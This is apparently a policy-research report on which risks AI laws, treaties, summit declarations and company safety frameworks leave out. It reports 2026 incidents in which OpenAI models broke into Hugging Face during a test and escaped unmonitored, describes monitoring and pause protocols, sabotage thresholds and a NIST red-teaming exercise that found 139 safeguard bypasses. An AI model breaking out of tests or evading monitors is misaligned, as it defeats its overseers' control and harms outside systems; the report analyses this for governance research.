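The EU AI Act's military exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022, the member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, added defence and national security to the exclusion in their version. The European Parliament didn't ask for this, but the final law kept the broader exclusion. It applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can also cover private contractors.

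Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* reconstructs part of the bargaining, using more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and interviews with people who attended. It concludes that France led a campaign to let police and border officials get around the law's ban on certain uses of AI in public spaces. A later summary, Investigate Europe's *Govts. allegedly lobbied to dilute AI Act* (2025), reports that governments also gained leeway to use AI at borders and in predictive policing.

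A match between request and edit is stronger evidence of influence here than it is for the EU code. Google could only ask the drafters for a change, but the governments in the Council had to approve the law and could withhold approval until they got one. They clearly wanted the broader exclusion and had the power to obtain it.

The governments' motive is less clear. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state alone, so a government could favour the exclusion on constitutional grounds without planning to spy on anyone. But governments may have wanted the clause because the treaty protects them less than they would like. There would have been little need to argue over it if the treaty had already settled the matter, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a state can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

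The same judgment is a reason for caution about Investigate Europe's most alarming claim, that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations or political protests. Where the national security exclusion doesn't apply, the law allows police to use live facial recognition only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires prior authorisation. How easily police could avoid those limits depends on how courts interpret the exclusion. Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* points out that the law also doesn't protect people outside the EU whose visa applications officials process with AI.

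### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty also leaves out defence and national security. Nobody had to lobby for the defence exclusion, because the organisation's 1949 statute puts national defence outside its remit. National security is within that remit, so states had to negotiate an exemption for it. The UN panel's non-military mandate is similar to the defence exclusion.

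A clause in a published draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention is weak evidence that the states ever accepted it. In the July 2023 draft, *Convention on AI and human rights* (Council of Europe, 2023), an asterisk marks provisions that the committee's chair had proposed but the states had not yet discussed. Other provisions had preliminary agreement. Even in December, after a second reading, the states kept a formal right to reconsider everything, according to a note on the text (Council of Europe, 2023).

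Campaigners anticipated the exemptions. In ARTICLE 19's open letter *AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, a coalition of groups urged negotiators to cover companies as fully as public bodies and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) proposed a compromise in which states could exempt national security and defence activities only if those activities complied with international human rights law.

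The final text was closer to what governments wanted. According to the European Commission (2025), the convention excludes national security activities "with the understanding that" states conduct them lawfully. The assembly had wanted to make lawful conduct a condition of the exemption, which would have made it easier to argue that a state breaking human rights law had lost its exemption. The wording still keeps states from presenting the exemption as permission to ignore other treaties.

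The final text also loosened the rules for companies, in this case under pressure from outside Europe. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported an American-led push to leave private companies out of the treaty. The United States, Canada and Japan are only observers at the Council of Europe, and Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes how the wish to keep all three involved conflicted with the position of the European Commission, which wanted companies included. Under the final text, each state may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* concludes that the American approach won because the members preferred more participants to a wider scope.

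Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects both exemptions to limit the treaty's effect and criticises the restrictions on who could take part in the talks. But only one of the exemptions clearly resulted from diplomatic pressure. European governments had already excluded national security from their own AI law, so they needed little American encouragement to do the same in a treaty.

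### Four summit declarations

Since 2023, governments have held AI summits, each ending in a declaration that they negotiate in advance and sign voluntarily. The host wants as many signatures as possible, so signs of diplomatic pressure should be easy to find in these texts.

| Summit | Signatories | Loss of control | Misuse by states | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Named, with a warning of possible catastrophic harm | Absent | None of those attending |
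| Seoul, May 2024, ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Described, including AI that evades oversight or copies itself | Absent | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Absent | Absent | United States and United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Absent | Absent | No major AI power |

Governments do not acknowledge in any of these texts that a state might use AI against its own people. When the Seoul ministers discussed chemical and biological weapons, they mentioned only the risk that AI could help "non-state actors", not states. The UN panel's list of evidence gaps also omits misuse by states.

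So far the declarations fit the pattern expected from diplomatic pressure, except in how they treat loss of control. Diplomatic pressure would be expected to leave that scenario in, because it accuses no government, and China and the United States both signed a text about it at Bletchley. The Paris declaration omitted it. A draft from 30 January 2025, which Transformer's *Leaked* published before the Paris summit, already barely mentioned risks, so the omission was not a last-minute concession to the countries that did not sign.

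The two main countries that declined to sign the Paris declaration had different objections. The United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Aletihad, 2026). The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Britain therefore refused partly because the declaration covered too little about danger, so critics can't assume that every government that refused was objecting to frank discussion of risk.

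A year later, both governments signed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The words "risk", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear in it. The section on secure AI says only that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", and it praises voluntary, industry-led measures. News reports on the declaration in Aletihad and Dawn both mention surveillance and misinformation among the safety risks, but the declaration mentions neither.

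Negotiators softened at least one phrase. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, became a "Trusted AI Commons" during the talks. The draft of 10 February, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already used the new name nine days before the summit meeting. Its section on security was word for word the same as in the final version.

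The draft also shows that India did not water down the declaration at the last moment to win the American signature. That would have been plausible, because India published the text a day late to collect more signatories and the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Between 10 February and publication, however, the negotiators made only small corrections to spelling and grammar, so any concessions to Washington on the wording came earlier. India may also have written a mild text from the start because it wanted a summit about access to AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a general shift in the agenda from safety towards adoption and development.

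Governments' wish to promote AI therefore explains the later declarations better than diplomatic pressure does, although the two are hard to separate. Governments that disagree about repression, regulation and the dangers of advanced AI can still agree on wanting more of AI's benefits. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, saw the wide support, especially from the United States, as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". That may be too harsh on the poorer countries that signed, many of which have their own good reasons to want cheaper access to AI.

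The evidence on loss of control was growing when the subject disappeared, so weak evidence can't explain the omission. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which covers the subject at length, appeared in the same month as the New Delhi declaration.

A more specific text tends to attract fewer signatures. At one of the separate summits on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on responsible use, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Burnham will also have to choose between specific wording and more signatures for his G20 compact. Its drafts should show whether governments will put loss of control back into a shared text or settle again for one that everyone can sign.

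### The IPCC's 2014 summary

Climate science offers a clearer test because the scientists' text and the governments' text are both public. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin for six days in April 2014 to approve the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. They negotiated only the summary for policymakers, and because they had to reach consensus, a single government could block a sentence. The scientists could refuse a change that contradicted the underlying chapters. When neither side would give way, the easiest solution was to delete the passage.

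Governments deleted or altered several paragraphs and figures. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, compared the approved summary with a leaked draft and found that one of the most conspicuous cuts was to the grouping of countries by income. The draft had sorted countries into four groups, from high to low income, and its diagrams showed that emissions were rising mainly because of population and economic growth in developing countries, especially China.

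Developing countries objected to the graphs. They feared that rich countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change, would use the graphs to reopen the question of who should pay for it, according to The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*. The fear was reasonable, because the 1992 climate treaty divides countries into fixed lists with different duties, and the scientists' grouping by current income, though accurate, would have suggested another way to share the burden.

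The material that governments deleted from the 33-page summary stayed in the full 16-chapter report. A researcher could still find every figure there, but a minister who read only the summary would not have known the figures existed. In the terms used for AI reports, this is closer to a bare mention than to a withheld finding.

The participants disagreed about how much harm this had done. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He thought the representatives faced a conflict of interest, because many of them also negotiated climate treaties for their countries. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the report, was less critical. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he rejects the suggestion that the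 document had become a summary "by policymakers", though he would have liked more agreement. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Edenhofer had led the process and governments had cut the section on Stavins's own chapter.

The IPCC has also published the comments governments submitted before the meeting, each with a number and either the government's name or a reference to the passage. Readers can therefore compare a written objection with the draft and the approved text, although some decisive objections came only at the meeting itself. Nothing comparable exists for the AI summits. The New Delhi draft of 10 February carries a notice limiting it to "a specific community of recipients" and doesn't record which government asked for which words.

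## AI companies' safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft leave out many of the same scenarios as governments do. Companies can be as frank as they like in these frameworks, which don't need the agreement of dozens of governments as summit declarations do. All six frameworks deal with biological or chemical attacks, but none has a category for governments that use AI against their own people.

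The design of companies' frameworks explains much of what they leave out. Companies test what a model can do, and these tests can't show who will use the model or why. But the design doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same year that Google started tracking manipulation.

### From threat model to safeguard

METR proposed the basic scheme in 2023, and most companies have followed it. A company starts with a threat model, which is an account of how a person or the AI itself could cause a disaster. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the disaster becomes a realistic danger. Its staff test each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must apply safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model.

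OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development for a model that reaches the Critical one. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the decision.

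OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how this works in practice. The threat is an attacker, or the model itself, breaking into well-defended computer systems. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many such systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule this out for Astra. That doubt was enough for it to restrict work on the model at once, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

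### The six frameworks and the scenario list

The table uses the versions that appear to be in force in late 2026. These are Anthropic's framework of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the framework xAI (2026) published in June, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). A main category is a type of risk that a company singles out for thresholds, tests or special safeguards, so "none" doesn't mean that the framework never mentions the risk.

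| Scenario | Companies with a main category for it | Nearest passage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Government misuse | None | Anthropic on users "backed by top-tier states" |
| Power seizure | None | Anthropic on disruptions to the "global balance of power" |
| Loss of control | Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | OpenAI on AI self-improvement; Microsoft on advanced autonomy |
| Military use | None | Anthropic on automated weapons research |
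| Misuse by a company's leadership | None | Anthropic's recommendation on insiders, including the chief executive |
| Harm from internal deployment | None | Rules on internal models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Biological or chemical attack | All six | |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft | |
| Mass manipulation | Google | A separate OpenAI document on legal requirements; xAI on models that deceive users |
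| Concentration of economic power | None | |
| Gradual loss of human influence | None | |
| Interactions among many agents | None | |

Two companies are hard to fit into the table. xAI sorts risks by how a model behaves, so its entries are based on the examples it gives. Microsoft's entries follow the "tracked high-risk capabilities" it first defined in 2025 and describes in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a statement to the OECD.

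The strangest gap is in Anthropic's framework, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers automated research. A lack of evidence can't explain the omission, because Anthropic has published much of the evidence that criminals and spies use AI for hacking, and its own models have broken into outsiders' systems. Anthropic limits the policy to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". OpenAI evidently ranks hacking higher, since cybersecurity was the first category in which it declared a model Critical.

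Anthropic has also changed which actors it names. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current threshold for novel weapons covers only chemical and biological ones, and describes a "well-resourced team" with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team could work for a state, but Anthropic no longer mentions states in that threshold. When it revised the threshold in May 2026, Anthropic said the aim was to "better track the threat model of concern", but that doesn't explain much. The policy still mentions states elsewhere, as possible thieves of a model and as backers of dangerous users.

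### What a test of one model can't show

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm would be either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Police use of a chatbot to find protesters would fail most of these criteria. It is plausible, since Chinese users have already tried something similar with Claude. But nobody can tell from a test score how many people the police would arrest, and police tracked protesters long before chatbots existed. The harm builds up over years, and a court can sometimes undo part of it. Repression can also ruin many lives without killing thousands or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. An official who applied the five criteria honestly would leave surveillance out, even if they had no wish to protect a government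 customer.

The frameworks leave out gradual social changes for similar reasons. If voters and officials hand over their decisions to AI over twenty years, no single model crosses a threshold. Concentration of economic power depends on market shares and contracts, which a company can't assess by testing a model.

Relying on capability tests also makes it hard for a framework to cover the company's own leaders. Testers usually try to find out what an outsider could get from a product with its filters in place, or from a stolen copy. An executive can ask an engineer to remove the filters. A framework could limit what each employee may do, but a capability test wouldn't show whether those limits worked.

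xAI has taken the focus on the model furthest. In August 2025 xAI (2025) divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. By the end of that year it was sorting them by "individual model behaviors": how easily users can abuse a model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving people, and whether it has abilities such as hacking. One behaviour can matter to several scenarios. Better hacking, for example, makes a rogue AI more dangerous but barely affects bioterrorism, as xAI (2025) explains. This is a sensible way to organise tests, but the customer's identity isn't a behaviour of the model, so it has no place in the scheme.

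Companies can keep a risk that is hard to measure if they care enough about it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good example. One way for a model to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic illustrates what doubling means with some arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these give

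3 × 3 = 9

times as much "effective" scale. At double the pace, developers would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81.

It is very hard to tell whether this has happened, and whether AI caused it. Anthropic has reworded the definition twice since February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research a great deal but other sources of progress had slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant.

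No company has published a comparable effort to define when a model makes mass surveillance too easy, although that threshold might be simpler to measure. A tester could compare how much one analyst can do in a day with and without a model. Difficulty of measurement is therefore only part of the reason companies leave this risk out, and their priorities must be another part.

### Persuasion at OpenAI and manipulation at Google

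OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first framework, published in December 2023. A model would reach the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

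In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to handle many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a model at the old Critical level for persuasion would be a disaster by almost any standard. His objection is a good one, since OpenAI removed its description of an extreme danger on the grounds that the category didn't involve severe harm. Mowshowitz also asked o3, an OpenAI model, about the change. Its response described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject for research, though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence.

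Persuasion might still fail the other criteria, since propaganda is old and its effects are hard to measure. Despite the measurement problem, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, covering models that could change beliefs and behaviour at scale, according to AINews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the change for the company, wrote that the threshold builds on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people.

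The two companies sell similar products and could read the same studies. If manipulation were impossible to measure, neither could have set a threshold for it. Google had paid researchers to work on measuring it, so a company's ability to measure a risk depends partly on whether it has decided to study that risk.

The law then led OpenAI to return to the subject, thirteen months after the company had decided that persuasion didn't belong in its main framework. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the EU code of practice and California's law. The document sets risk tiers for the four risks that the EU code requires: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

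OpenAI hasn't quite contradicted itself. Its newer document calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of the company's approach and applies the relevant parts of it to legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company may still believe that manipulation is a lesser danger. But someone who read only the better-known Preparedness Framework would think that OpenAI had no thresholds for manipulation.

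### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The third version of the policy ended that unconditional promise.

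Anthropic's reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others with weaker protections continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now publishes a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

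Some promises remain but are now conditional. If Anthropic has a clear lead and is about to build a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that others are just as dangerous, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve. Normally, approval from the chief executive and one other officer is enough.

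A critic can point out that Anthropic loosened its commitments as they came closer to binding it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it had reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached one of the old research thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). A smaller change in 2025 had similar timing. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, and eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level.

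These dates don't prove a motive, and the evidence from February is mixed. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk of sabotage by its models. The company had concluded that its latest model was below the threshold, but it published a report on sabotage anyway.

The revision also added misuse by a company's own leadership, a scenario that reputational pressure should have kept out. For models that cross the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic explains briefly but clearly that staff use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public versions, and that someone might modify a model without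 permission. By the standard used here, Anthropic has analysed misuse by leadership.

However, the passage is on the list for the industry, not among Anthropic's own plans, which are more modest. The company will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", which is useful only if whoever reads the logs can act against the insiders involved. The company doesn't mention the chief executive there, and he shares final approval of its risk assessments under the same policy.

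Anthropic's new Risk Reports could help outsiders find other omissions, because each must give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. "Catastrophic" generally means existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A coup in a large country might qualify, but the phone-monitoring platform in Mali wouldn't. Anthropic's policy also requires an officer to review major contracts for consistency with it, and these might include a contract with a security service. But the policy sets no threshold for surveillance, so the officer would have little to check such a contract against.

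### Changes at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Revisions at the other companies have mostly added risks. Meta's first framework, later updated to version 1.1, dealt with chemical, biological and cyber risks. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, explaining in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that more capable and more personalised AI needs stronger protections. The change came before that summer's test incidents but after both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* had covered loss of control.

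Google revised its framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, says the new version puts misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and automated AI research in a single category, and raises the security standard to stop insiders and "well-resourced non-state actors" from stealing models. The commentary welcomes the higher standard but calls the new governance section thin, because Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

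Microsoft is the most explicit about what a framework is for. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says that the company studies a range of possible risks and includes those with the highest priority. Microsoft leaves the rest to a wider programme, and the 2026 version leaves less capable models to that programme too. This division of work is fair if the wider programme covers the missing scenarios.

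### Models used and tested inside the company

Companies wrote most of their safeguards with public use in mind, but by 2026 the most dangerous models were often ones the public couldn't use. Three of the frameworks have rules for such models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed before. Its regular reports must cover any such model, including at least those that do large-scale research without human help. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google would review the safety case before large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research, as well as before public launches.

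OpenAI's framework covers the risk that a misaligned model could do harm when used internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, calls this "much better" than the first version's single sentence on alignment, but criticizes the company for mostly not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The 2026 incidents exposed a gap in these rules. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had monitored the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model that escaped had no monitoring because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced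 the safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, as it explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. But the companies had treated testing as a way to find danger and had given too little thought to the danger of the test itself. Anthropic had also overlooked this. Its rules on internal models concern sabotage and automated research, so a hacking exercise that reached real companies wouldn't have triggered them.

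Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, have made a more general complaint. They told reporters in September 2026 that companies often run their strongest models internally without key safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that this may have contributed to some of the incidents, though he didn't name any. He also argued that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. Chan had just published a paper on automated AI research with senior figures at the companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

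OpenAI has changed its practices considerably since July. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

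In August OpenAI announced that it would rework the Preparedness Framework. It insisted that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another escape followed in September, and OpenAI paused training again. That month it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. By November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

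For now, OpenAI's blog posts are a better guide to its internal safeguards than its framework, which still appears to be the April 2025 text. This makes the framework look worse than the company's practice, but a blog post is easier to abandon quietly. It is also unclear who will do the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

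### Usage policies, constitutions and the law

Other company documents cover some of the missing scenarios. A usage policy can forbid customers from using a model to track dissidents, for example, and the company doesn't have to test the model to set that rule. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about terms of this type. But a company can negotiate exceptions for a large customer, and it has to discover a breach before it can act.

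Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further. It describes the character and values that Anthropic tries to train into the model. Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This covers both power seizure and misuse by the company's leadership. However, the constitution applies only to the general-purpose models that Anthropic offers widely. Executives with bad intentions could train another model without it, though they would still need engineers, who might refuse.

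The September 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Microsoft has people review individual uses. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that in the year to June 2026 it carried out more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", a class that includes threats to human rights. This kind of process is well suited to finding government misuse because the reviewers consider the customer and the purpose. The total doesn't show how many cases involved police or armies, or how often Microsoft turned down a use.

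The law fills only some of these gaps. The EU code led OpenAI to cover manipulation again, but the code's list of required risks omits surveillance and abuse by a company's leaders. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The single-incident requirement excludes slow harm, and the bill also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

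The last exclusion is understandable, because a state has little power over federal agencies. But it lets a company comply fully with California's law without considering what the federal government might do with its models.

### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. The company therefore has more to lose by omitting a risk from these disclosures than from a safety framework.

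SpaceX, which owns xAI, submitted a US securities filing in May 2026. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes its "unvarnished disclosures" about a wide range of legal and regulatory risks from xAI's chatbot, Grok. Six weeks later, xAI published the current version of its safety framework, which is organised around how models behave. The filing covered risks well beyond those that model tests can find.

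Lawyers write risk factors to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to list anything that might lose it money, however unlikely. A mention in a filing is therefore weak evidence that executives expect the harm. Filings can also omit harms that don't threaten investors. If a government pays a company well to help monitor its citizens and nobody sues, investors lose nothing and the lawyers have no reason to mention it.

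Anthropic filed its own offering documents in October 2026, and the most useful comparison between them and the safety framework concerns government customers. The company lost federal business over its dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute plainly matters to investors, but it doesn't correspond to any of the framework's four thresholds.

### Independent ratings

Outside groups have graded the frameworks, mainly on how well companies manage the risks they have chosen. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

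Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of accidents and regulation. Stelling and colleagues found that few of the companies search systematically for risks they don't already know about. Companies start with a short list of risks and test for those, so they can miss other risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have since revised their frameworks, so their scores are out of date.

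The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is more recent and covers the companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. Reviewers for the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grade companies in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five domains. The reviewers credited its transparency, research, governance and comparatively well-established framework. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran broader tests and worked with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

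Anthropic received the top grade a few months after giving up its unconditional promise to pause, so the top grade doesn't prove that a company's commitments have become stricter. Anthropic also has no threshold for cyberattacks, which five lower-ranked or unranked rivals track. The reviewers flagged the industry's turn towards military AI as an emerging source of harm, but no company has made military AI a main category in its framework.

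## Unpublished findings and insiders' accounts

Outside graders depend largely on what AI companies publish. Employees and officials also know about finished work that was never published, and some have described it to journalists. Their accounts come closer to revealing motives than the documents do, but most of them concern withheld findings rather than missing scenarios. Official reports discuss hacking at length, for example, even if a testing centre withholds its own results on it. A critic who confuses the two will overstate how many scenarios the reports leave out.

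### The red-teaming study of October 2024

In the last months of the Biden administration, NIST tried out a programme called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI. It included red teaming, in which people look for an AI system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes two exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run.

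The first exercise was online and open to all adult US residents. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three language models in everyday settings, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a security conference on 24–26 October 2024. Four companies had submitted office software built on generative AI. Two groups of testers tried to make it fail in six categories of risk, and judged how useful NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was for such tests.

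The testers, around 40 researchers, found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Wired, which broke the story in August 2025, reported that the failures included misinformation and leaks of personal data, and that testers found some of NIST's risk categories too loosely defined to use. The count is a poor measure of danger, because some of the 139 may be trivial and outsiders cannot check. The comments on NIST's guide were probably more useful, since companies could have applied them to other products.

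NIST never published the report. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on a Williams College website, one participant wrote that it was January 2025 and that readers should "draw your own conclusions". This hints that the timing mattered, but the participant may not have known how NIST decided. Unnamed sources told Wired that NIST held back this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One of them, who had worked at NIST, said publishing had become very difficult even under Biden.

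If those sources are right, the new administration didn't have to order anything, because officials expected it to object and acted accordingly, as the administrators in Bachrach and Baratz's Springdale did. But NIST also had its own reason to hesitate, because the study criticised its guide. A report finished just before a change of president can also easily get stuck for bureaucratic reasons. The Decoder points out that new federal guidelines call for the same kind of testing, so the administration evidently didn't object to red teaming in principle.

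The organisers were still cautious a year later. Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as their partner in the online exercise but refer to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" in the second exercise. They write that their conference presentation covers "scientifically significant results" but do not print any. Some findings may therefore have reached specialists but not the companies and legislators who could have used them.

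### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Staff of the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that tests advanced models, had not been invited. Axios reported the following week that the institute faced cuts in the administration's mass firings of recently hired employees. Axios could not establish whether officials had singled out the institute because it worked on safety or because most of its staff were new and easy to dismiss.

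Days after the summit, Britain became the first to rename its institute, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The announcement said explicitly that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

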